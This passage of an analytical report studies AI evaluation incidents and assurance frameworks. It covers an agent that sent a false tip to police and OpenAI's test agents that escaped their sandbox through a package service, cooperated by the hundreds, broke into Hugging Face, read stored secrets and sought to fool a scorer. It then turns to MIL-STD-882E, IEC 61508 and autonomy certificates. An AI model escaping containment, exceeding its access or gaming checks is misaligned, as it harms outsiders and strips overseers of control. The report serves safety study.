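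According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their system, which Anthropic did not control, had marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it.

The delay also shows a limit of the search of 481 million transcripts. Anthropic published the results on 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip. The search may not have covered this run, or it may have missed the tip or ranked it below the break-ins. It was a search for the most serious hacking incidents, so it was poorly suited to finding a false statement on an ordinary web form.

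Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Claude models had also filed visa forms during tests. In response to the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, not only those that involve hacking. It plans to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

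### Weighing realism against risk

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety tests inform decisions about whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Switching off the internet during a test could mislead the people making those decisions, because the model may look less capable or better behaved than it is. Live websites also change, fail and contain unexpected material, which is hard to reproduce in a copy.

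In the tests that led to the four break-ins, though, the open connection added danger without adding any realism that the testers wanted, because Anthropic and Irregular had designed those tests to run offline. The connection may even have made the results weaker evidence, because the models spent hours on targets unrelated to the exercise.

The benefit of realism is also complicated. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring improved the results considerably if the description was correct and worsened them considerably if it was wrong. On this evidence, testers could make some sealed tests more informative,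 without connecting them to anything, by preventing agents from misunderstanding what the tests are for.

That solution may not work for hacking tests. Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, whereas Anthropic's models did severe harm in simulation only when they thought something was fake. To find out what such a model does when it believes its victim is real, testers need a very convincing imitation. Using a real victim would answer the question but harm someone who had not agreed to take part.

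Testers can choose an option between a sealed network and the open internet, such as saving copies of web pages or letting agents load live pages while blocking anything that submits data. Haiku 4.5 could then have filled in the police form without the police receiving it. But Claude used link shorteners to get around fetch limits, which suggests that read-only access is harder to enforce than no access.

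The strongest objection to permanently banning live internet access in tests is that released agents will use it. If no test includes it, customers will be the first to see how a new model behaves there, and they often have less monitoring than Anthropic does. It would be safer to begin with sealed tests, then allow a small live trial with the released safeguards switched on, a person watching, and only websites whose owners have agreed to take part. Hacking tests without cyber classifiers should stay sealed, because their purpose is to find out how much damage a model can do.

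## An isolated test whose isolation failed: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Anthropic's agents got online through a connection that someone had left open by mistake. OpenAI had more reason to consider its test isolated, because it had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents still escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

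### The intended set-up

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must find and exploit a security flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. OpenAI was measuring the maximum capabilities of its models, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release. Like AISI and Anthropic, it had switched off the cyber classifiers. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

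Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use one internal service, which fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) called this setup a "highly isolated environment".

The test environment had a route to the internet, so it was not strictly isolated. Agents could send requests to a package service, which needed its own internet connection to fetch packages. Calling the environment "isolated" therefore meant assuming that the service's software, which was supposed to do nothing but fetch packages, had no flaw an agent could use. The agents found such a flaw and got out through the service.

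Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents cooperated across separate sandboxes and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### From the first warnings to the disclosure

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

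| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of the package service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt service |
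| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9–13 July | Agents misuse accounts on outside services and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

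The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the activity, and the company reported it to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

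According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The attacking agents, by contrast, were running without cyber classifiers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines.

### The assumptions behind the isolation

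OpenAI's confidence that the test could not hurt anyone depended on the package service being secure. Events in early July had disproved this before the attack on Hugging Face began. After the outage, OpenAI blocked the flaw it knew about and removed the passwords that agents had misused. Within about a day of the restart, the agents got back online through a different flaw. Repairing one flaw gives little evidence about how many others remain, especially when the agents have just shown that they can find them. The restart on 7 July therefore needed stronger evidence than the original launch.

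Another assumption was that the runs were independent, but every sandbox could reach the same package service, and agents used it to share what they learned. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, but on average only 1.2 agents get out. If agents share their discoveries, one success can let out all 1,200.

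Something close to this happened at Hugging Face. According to METR, quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), hundreds of agents were using one agent's method of attack within hours. Testing one agent in one sandbox could not have revealed this risk, however long the test ran. The effect resembles that of the saved progress that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analysed, except that here one agent could continue where another had stopped.

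OpenAI also relied on alerts leading staff to stop a run. On 27 June the monitor raised an alert, and staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was reaching beyond its sandbox, but they let it continue. Their decision is easier to understand in a hacking test, where signs of hacking are expected. A rule based on where the activity was directed would have been more useful than one based on how suspicious it looked, since an agent should not scan machines outside its task.

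Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know how extensively the agents were cooperating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

Even after the alert that did lead to a stop, staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and they began at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A safety case that relies on monitoring needs evidence about the staff who respond to alerts as well as the software, for example from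 drills that measure how often staff stop a run after an alert and how long they take.

Finally, the test relied on agents failing harmlessly when they faced impossible tasks. ExploitGym had noted that some tasks might have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

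The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, in case it checked how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Testers therefore can't assume that agents will leave outsiders alone when an attack would gain nothing.

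### Why isolation has to be tested against the model inside

A software sandbox holds only as long as nothing inside it can find a usable flaw. ExploitGym measures how well a model finds and uses flaws, so a higher score weakens the argument that the sandbox will contain the model. The developer learns the score only after the model has been running in the sandbox for some time.

An isolation claim that was true for last year's model can therefore become false even if nobody changes the sandbox. AISI's permission for internet access went out of date in a similar way, but OpenAI relied on a barrier, which feels more permanent than a permission. A useful claim would specify the model, the number of copies running at once, and how long each may work. The time limit matters because OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the unauthorised cooperation as their reasoning effort increased,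 so a short escape trial would have understated the danger.

The most direct evidence would come from an escape trial like the one Anthropic now asks outside testers to run, but with as many copies of the model and as much time as the real test will allow. OpenAI's engineers had validated the sandbox, but their agents found flaws the validation had missed. A trial with the prototype itself might have found those flaws before the real test.

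If testers run such a trial inside a second sandbox, as Anthropic recommends, that sandbox can't depend on the same software as the first. If the model fails to escape, that is good evidence about the flaws it looked for, but much weaker evidence about a model released three months later. A sandbox with no connection at all is a better starting point because it gives an agent skilled at finding software flaws less to exploit. Testers would still have to check for forgotten connections, as Anthropic's tests showed.

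### Whether the set-up was avoidable

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told the news site The Stack that access to the package service was "entirely unnecessary". He said agents should request software from people or other agents outside the sandbox, who should put it in a read-only folder. He also asked why OpenAI had not made outgoing traffic impossible, and said high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction.

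His design would have removed the weak point but created other problems. People can't answer thousands of requests an hour, and a prompt injection could manipulate an agent that answers them. Loading the likely packages in advance would avoid most of these problems. OpenAI has since removed the service from the environment where these tests ran, so it can evidently manage without it. However, the company acknowledged in July that its stricter controls were slowing research.

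Keirstead also suspected that nobody was monitoring the environment. OpenAI's later account shows that security monitors were running and raised alerts, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not cover these tests.

OpenAI knew about the general danger before the incident. On 1 July one of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, warned in a public talk on sandboxes that an overzealous model might try to take control of the machine it runs on. He recommended small virtual machines that each have their own operating-system core, which he said made escape harder but not impossible. After the incident OpenAI made such machines compulsory for everything in the affected environment, so apparently not everything there had been using them. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

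The security company Bitdefender argues that OpenAI was at fault for not properly isolating its test system, and that talk of an AI "going rogue" misses the point. Researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* considered the techniques old and the kind that any capable human team would use. That supports Bitdefender's view, since defences against such techniques are already known. In August, Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating the incident.

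OpenAI argues that its controls balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and that the flaws were previously unknown. This is a reasonable defence of the original design, but a much less convincing one of the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the service the isolation depended on.

The agents' instructions probably mattered as well. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Unlike a cyber classifier, an instruction to stay within bounds doesn't stop an agent from attacking its intended target, so OpenAI might have been able to keep it without spoiling the measurement. Outsiders can't easily judge how much difference it would have made in July because,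 as Forlini notes, OpenAI has not published the agents' prompt.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's containment plan assumes that any one machine or service may fail. Risky tests must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly. OpenAI no longer allows high-risk work to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except that some tasks can use a store of cached web pages. That store is itself a permitted service, and agents had misused OpenAI's web cache in May. The extra layers should make a flaw in the store less damaging, but the claim of isolation still partly depends on it.

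OpenAI now requires a monitoring system to read agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. This threshold depends on both the model's capability and whether it uses tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

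Someone must now justify continuing, whereas under the old practice someone had to justify stopping. The staff who handled the alert on 27 June knew that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe. On 19 July, an hour's delay would have stopped the runs before agents read the stored secrets.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it tuned those monitors with knowledge of this incident, which makes the result look better than it should. An earlier warning would also have helped little without the new rule, since the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

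The alignment work aims to make models stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded the opposite, because models got credit for finishing a task even if they exploited their environment to do it. The company is also setting thresholds for intervening when such behaviour appears during training. For incident response, it is writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who must approve a restart, a decision for which nobody appears to have had clear responsibility in July.

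By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the prototype. It then paused part of the training of models intended for release. On 26 August some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, but OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. The company had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

The evidence that the new controls work comes mainly from OpenAI. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the incident. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement covered only how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. Greenblatt makes clear that the agreement did not cover whether the safeguards or planned repairs were effective. The alert of 27 June and the decision to restart on 7 July were therefore largely outside the independent review.

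## How a military software standard ties rigour to autonomy

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote most of their new rules after something had gone wrong. Engineers who build weapons and industrial plants have long had written rules for how much assurance work software needs before anyone relies on it. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) bases the amount on how freely the software acts and how much harm it could do.

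The current edition includes Change 1, an amendment from September 2023. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the amendment mainly added provisions on harm to civilians. The software tables are not in that document's list of changes. The amended edition was still in use in May 2026, when the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a US Air Force test centre, based its safety rules on it in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026).

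### Control instead of probability

For most hazards, the standard rates risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of thousands of similar pumps. Software fails when a situation arises that its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, and each program contains different mistakes. The standard describes estimating the failure probability of a software function as "difficult at best", so it replaces probability with the software's degree of control, which it divides into five categories.

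| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm, with no planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely in time |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a separate controller must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent protections against each hazard |
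| 4 | Influential | Gives operators safety-related information, but they don't need to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety-significant information |

The category depends on the system around the software, not its sophistication. A simple timer that fires a rocket motor is in category 1 if nothing can stop it. The same program can change category when engineers add a safety mechanism, much as the email assistant's risk changed with its configuration.

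The standard also defines four levels of severity. Meeting any one criterion is enough, and there is a similar scale for environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
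| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no days of work | Under $100,000 |

Combining the two scales gives a *software criticality index* from 1 to 5. A lower number means more work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
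| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a *level of rigour*, the minimum analysis and testing that the software needs.

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk on record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing | High |
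| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers confirm the rating | None | Not a safety matter |

Requirements analysis examines whether the software's intended behaviour is safe. Architecture analysis examines how the software's parts fit together, design analysis examines how each part works, and code analysis examines the program itself. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to provide more evidence of this kind.

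The last column of the table matters because the standard doesn't forbid skipping the work. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the programme manager must either pay for them or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. In a test, that representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk, and must be as senior as the person accepting it. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have had a named decision-maker, but Hugging Face would still have had no say, because the users' representative doesn't speak for outsiders.

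### An agent that can delete company records

Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its customer database and estimates that permanently losing the records would cost $2 million. A loss of that size makes the severity critical. If the agent can run the delete command with nobody watching and nothing to stop it, it belongs in category 1, and its index is 1.

The company then removes the agent's delete command. The agent can now only request a deletion, which a records manager carries out from an account the agent can't use. A separate program rejects any request that covers more than 50 records. Because a person completes each command and the program provides a second, independent check, the agent arguably moves to category 3, and its index rises to 3.

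| | Acting alone | With independent approval |
|---|---|---|
| Control category | 1 | 3 |
| Criticality index | 1 | 3 |
| Analyse requirements and architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse design and code | Yes | No |
| In-depth safety testing | Yes | Yes |
| Risk on record if the work is incomplete | High | Medium |

The company can therefore pay for the extra analysis or give up some of the agent's autonomy.

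This result depends heavily on the $2 million estimate. At $12 million, the severity would be catastrophic and the indices would be 1 and 2, so approval would save only the code analysis. If good backups cut the loss to $50,000, the index would be 4 with or without approval. The Air Force centre's rules call for assuming the worst credible outcome, which could include the backups failing too. If the company uses its backups to justify a lower severity, it shouldn't also count them as one of the independent protections that category 3 requires.

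The other main judgement is whether the approval step is independent. Without the limit of 50 records, the manager would be the only protection, and category 2 would be a safer choice. If the agent could get into the manager's account, the agent would be back in category 1.

Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. Under its rules, engineers therefore can't rate an accident as less likely than "occasional" (once in 100 to 999 cycles) when a major safeguard depends on a person. Suppose the agent requests 10,000 deletions a year and 1% of them are wrong. A manager with those error rates would let through between 0.1 and 10 wrong deletions a year. The approval step changes the index by the same two points whether the manager's error rate is high or low, so the company would still need to test its manager with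 planted errors.

The example also extends the standard beyond its wording. The control categories refer to hardware, and the definition of financial loss lists costs such as repairs, injuries, clean-up and fines. A database of customer records fits these terms only by analogy, so the company would be borrowing the standard's method rather than complying with it.

### Numerical targets in IEC 61508

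IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses failure rates instead. It applies to protective functions, such as a controller that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. Each function receives one of four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), depending on how much it must reduce risk. The targets below come from a summary by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial electronics.

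| Level | Failure rate per use, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Below 10⁻⁸ |

A control that has to restrain an agent every day falls under the hourly targets. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below λ:

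*T* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

This is the 3/*n* rule with hours instead of tasks. For SIL 4, λ is 10⁻⁸, so testing alone would take about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours.

Software testers can shorten testing time by running many copies at once. SIL 1 needs about 300,000 hours, which 1,000 copies could complete in under two weeks. For SIL 4, even 100,000 copies would need about four months. The software could not change during that time, and few AI products go that long without changes. At the strictest levels, most of the confidence therefore has to come from how engineers designed and checked the software, which is the part that language models make most difficult.

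### What a language model can't supply

The level-of-rigour tasks can only be done if someone can specify what the software should do. The instruction "Delete outdated records" doesn't specify which records to delete when a customer has closed one account and is disputing a bill on another. Companies use a language model for such work because nobody has written rules for every case. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the same difficulty in military projects, where requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined".

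The tasks for index 1 also include analysing the code. Engineers can read the harness, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which contain no written rule for when to delete a record. The guidebook warns that black-box AI components perform in unknown ways in untested situations.

Finally, the tasks assume that the software stays the same. The Air Force centre reviews high risks every year and whenever someone modifies the system. A new model would clearly count as a modification, but the rule is harder to apply to an agent that edits its own memory every day. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that an AI system may produce or select the evidence about itself. It recommends that safety arguments track which authority people have delegated, which evidence an AI generated and which events would invalidate the argument. That would help people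 notice when an argument no longer holds, but would not make the model's behaviour easier to inspect.

Taken literally, the standard would still let a language model act alone without further analysis if the worst outcome was a loss of under $100,000 and no lost working days. Severity that low counts as negligible, the only level at which category 1 software falls under index 4. Index 4 requires only testing, which a language model can fully satisfy. Above that level, someone would have to add safeguards or formally accept a risk that the required analysis had not reduced. This is stricter than most current practice with agents, and it doesn't require estimating how likely the model is to misbehave.

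The Pentagon has been working on the gap. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition might follow, but they didn't say how many of the gaps concern AI. Their *Workforce Development* (2024) outlines a training course that includes a criticality index for machine learning and level-of-rigour tasks for AI. The outline doesn't explain these tools, so it doesn't show what would replace code analysis.

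*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) offers a similar matrix for engineers who use language models, with autonomy on one axis and impact on the other. It treats risk as a result of how people use a model, "not a fixed property of the model itself". Its intermediate levels require monitoring, validation before deployment and features that explain the model's reasoning. Monitoring and validation are reasonable substitutes for some of the missing analysis. Explanations are weaker evidence, because Mythos 5's stated reasoning misled the monitor that Anthropic used to review its transcripts.

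### Checking the controls instead of the model

Engineers can reasonably reply that they don't need to analyse the model if other software limits what it can do. Permissions, approval steps and sandboxes are ordinary programs. For the records agent, a programmer can write a requirement such as "no deletion runs without approval from the records manager's account", then inspect the code that enforces it and prevent anyone from changing that code without a review.

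The standard's order of preference for safeguards supports this approach. Engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard through design, then reduce it by changing the design, then add protective devices, then warnings, and only then rely on signs, procedures and training. Removing the agent's delete command comes near the top of that list. An instruction in the prompt is most like a sign or a procedure, and the standard advises against relying on those alone when the possible harm is critical or catastrophic. By that reasoning, Yue's request that her agent wait for approval was the weakest kind of safeguard.

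The approval software that takes on this burden must itself be assured, because the standard counts anything that engineers install to reduce a critical hazard as a safety-critical item in its own right. If the approval software wrongly allows a deletion, nothing after it will stop the deletion, so a cautious engineer would put that software in category 1 and do all the work for index 1. This is realistic for a few hundred lines of code but much harder for a sandbox that includes an operating system and a package service.

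The approval software must also stay out of the agent's reach. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for an agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. One claim is that the agent has no access to the safety case or its review process, and that the company enforces and monitors this restriction. The safety case also relies on several checking tools, because one may catch what another misses. If the agent helped build them all, they might all miss the same problems. RobotCorp therefore records who wrote each tool and counts only those the agent never worked on. The same precaution would suit any company whose coding agent maintains the software that restricts it.

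Even with a well-built control, one remaining risk is that the agent may attack the control itself. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in 1 in 100 tasks, and the approval software fails by accident in 1 in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying the two gives one unauthorised deletion in a million tasks. That calculation is wrong if the agent looks for the cases in which the software fails, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service. MIL-STD-882E deals with accidents, so its level-of-rigour tasks need to be combined with escape trials like those described earlier.

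Research on how to combine such evidence is at an early stage. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, proposes certifying agents in three layers. It argues that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them. The paper notes that aviation and car-making went through a similar stage, but that companies are already using language model agents in safety-critical settings.

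The tests at Meta showed that harm can also come from actions that the controls allow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, counts this among the weaknesses of current safeguards and cites a benchmark of 2,000 cases on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The records agent can't delete a customer, but if it has permission to edit, it can replace every address in the database with a blank. It could also give the manager a false reason for a deletion, and the manager could approve it even though the approval software was working correctly. The company should therefore place each of the agent's permissions in the matrix separately. If unlimited editing could also destroy $2 million worth of records, and nobody has to approve the edits, the agent stays in category 1 for editing, with an index of 1.

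## Levels of autonomy and autonomy certificates

MIL-STD-882E grades software by what could stop it from causing an accident. Another approach grades an agent by how much it leaves for its user to do. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington define five such levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and propose certificates to record an agent's level.

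Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for ranking the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, traces them to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea equipment. The framework adopts the five levels from the essay and calls for stricter governance at each higher level, which makes every level an assurance threshold.

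### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. The user is whoever made the request, whether a person or another agent. The paper's running example is an agent that helps with a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request are the same at every level of autonomy.

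| Level | User's role | What happens in the example | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, while the agent suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code | The agent acts only when the user calls on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide it: the agent summarises reports and the user analyses data | The user can take over the agent's work at any time |
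| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the research and asks which topics to explore further | The user can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses sources and data, and asks only for passwords and a yes or no on the format | The user responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | The user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch |

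The names of the levels can be misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user. An "approver", the user at level 4, sees only the actions that someone has marked as important enough to need consent. If the owner of the email assistant has to approve every message, the assistant is close to level 1, because it can only propose.

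The example supports the essay's main claim, that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. Feng and colleagues therefore criticise safety frameworks that test only whether a model can complete a dangerous task by itself. If one agent can earn money alone and another needs a single click of approval, only the first would cross the framework's danger threshold, although the risks are similar.

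But a developer's choice of autonomy level doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. Yue meant her agent to work at level 4, but it deleted her emails without asking.

### What a certificate would state

An *autonomy certificate* would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. A third party would issue it, and Feng and colleagues suggest a government agency such as AISI, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument modelled on a safety case, to show that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

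Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent, which would help people who combine agents from several companies. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer must then apply again, though a minor update could get a faster review. Like Srivastava's expiry rules for test results, this requirement ties the evidence to a configuration. But a certificate covers much less than a safety case does. A level 3 certificate would be evidence that the agent consults its user, but not that the user gives good advice or that the agent's mistakes are harmless.

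### Measuring the level by adding help

Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation* to find an agent's level. Testers choose a success rate, *T*, and let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, they repeat the tasks with a user who only approves or rejects, as at level 4, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches *T*. The agent's level is set by the least involved user role with which it does so.

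The choice of *T* can therefore change the rating. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks alone and 92% with a user to approve its actions. It is a level 5 agent if *T* is 75% and a level 4 agent if *T* is 90%.

A more serious problem is that the test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, while the certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without help. An agent that deletes emails without asking, and often deletes the wrong ones, would fail the round in which it works alone. It would then get a lower autonomy rating than an agent that deletes the right emails without asking, although neither gives its owner a chance to object.

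To support a claim of "no higher than level 4", testers could instead refuse approval, or not reply, and check that the agent waits. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent acts without approval less than once in 1,000 times.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores the code that runs an agent for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it receives. Testers don't have to run the agent, which reduces both cost and risk, according to a later version of the paper. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't reveal how an agent and its user interact. That is true when the agent advises or collaborates with the user, but if the harness enforces an approval step, its code is better evidence of that limit than any number of conversations between them.

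### Recognising when to hand over

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the levels of driving automation into a six-level scale for agents and robots.

| Level | Agent's freedom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A factory arm that repeats fixed movements even if the part is missing |
| 1 | Supports a person's actions | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
| 2 | Acts alone on well-defined subtasks | A robot vacuum that needs help after it gets stuck |
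| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand over | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Acts alone within limits, and people can override it | A warehouse robot inside a fenced site |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | A farming system that plans, plants and harvests without oversight |

The step from level 2 to level 3 depends on whether the agent recognises its own limits. In their introduction, Shapira and colleagues, including Mirsky, placed the Northeastern agents at level 2 because the agents could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner.

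A low rating on this scale therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe. Ash, a level 2 agent, wiped its own email set-up. A company that demanded extra evidence only from level 3 upwards would exempt the agents that are worst at recognising trouble. The ability to hand over to a person is more useful as a condition for granting autonomy. Testers can measure this by giving an agent tasks that it shouldn't finish alone and counting how often it calls someone in time.

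### How much autonomy people give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use agents outside tests. It drew on whole sessions from Claude Code and on 998,481 individual tool calls by customers' own software. Claude classified the data because privacy limits prevented staff from reading it. The tool calls came from many kinds of agent, but Anthropic could not link them into sessions or see what happened to the output.

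The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found, in separate data on Claude Code, that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

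The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, along with better models. This supports the claim that autonomy and capability can change independently. A rule that requires a new review only when the model changes would miss some increases in autonomy, because users can let an agent run for much longer on the same model.

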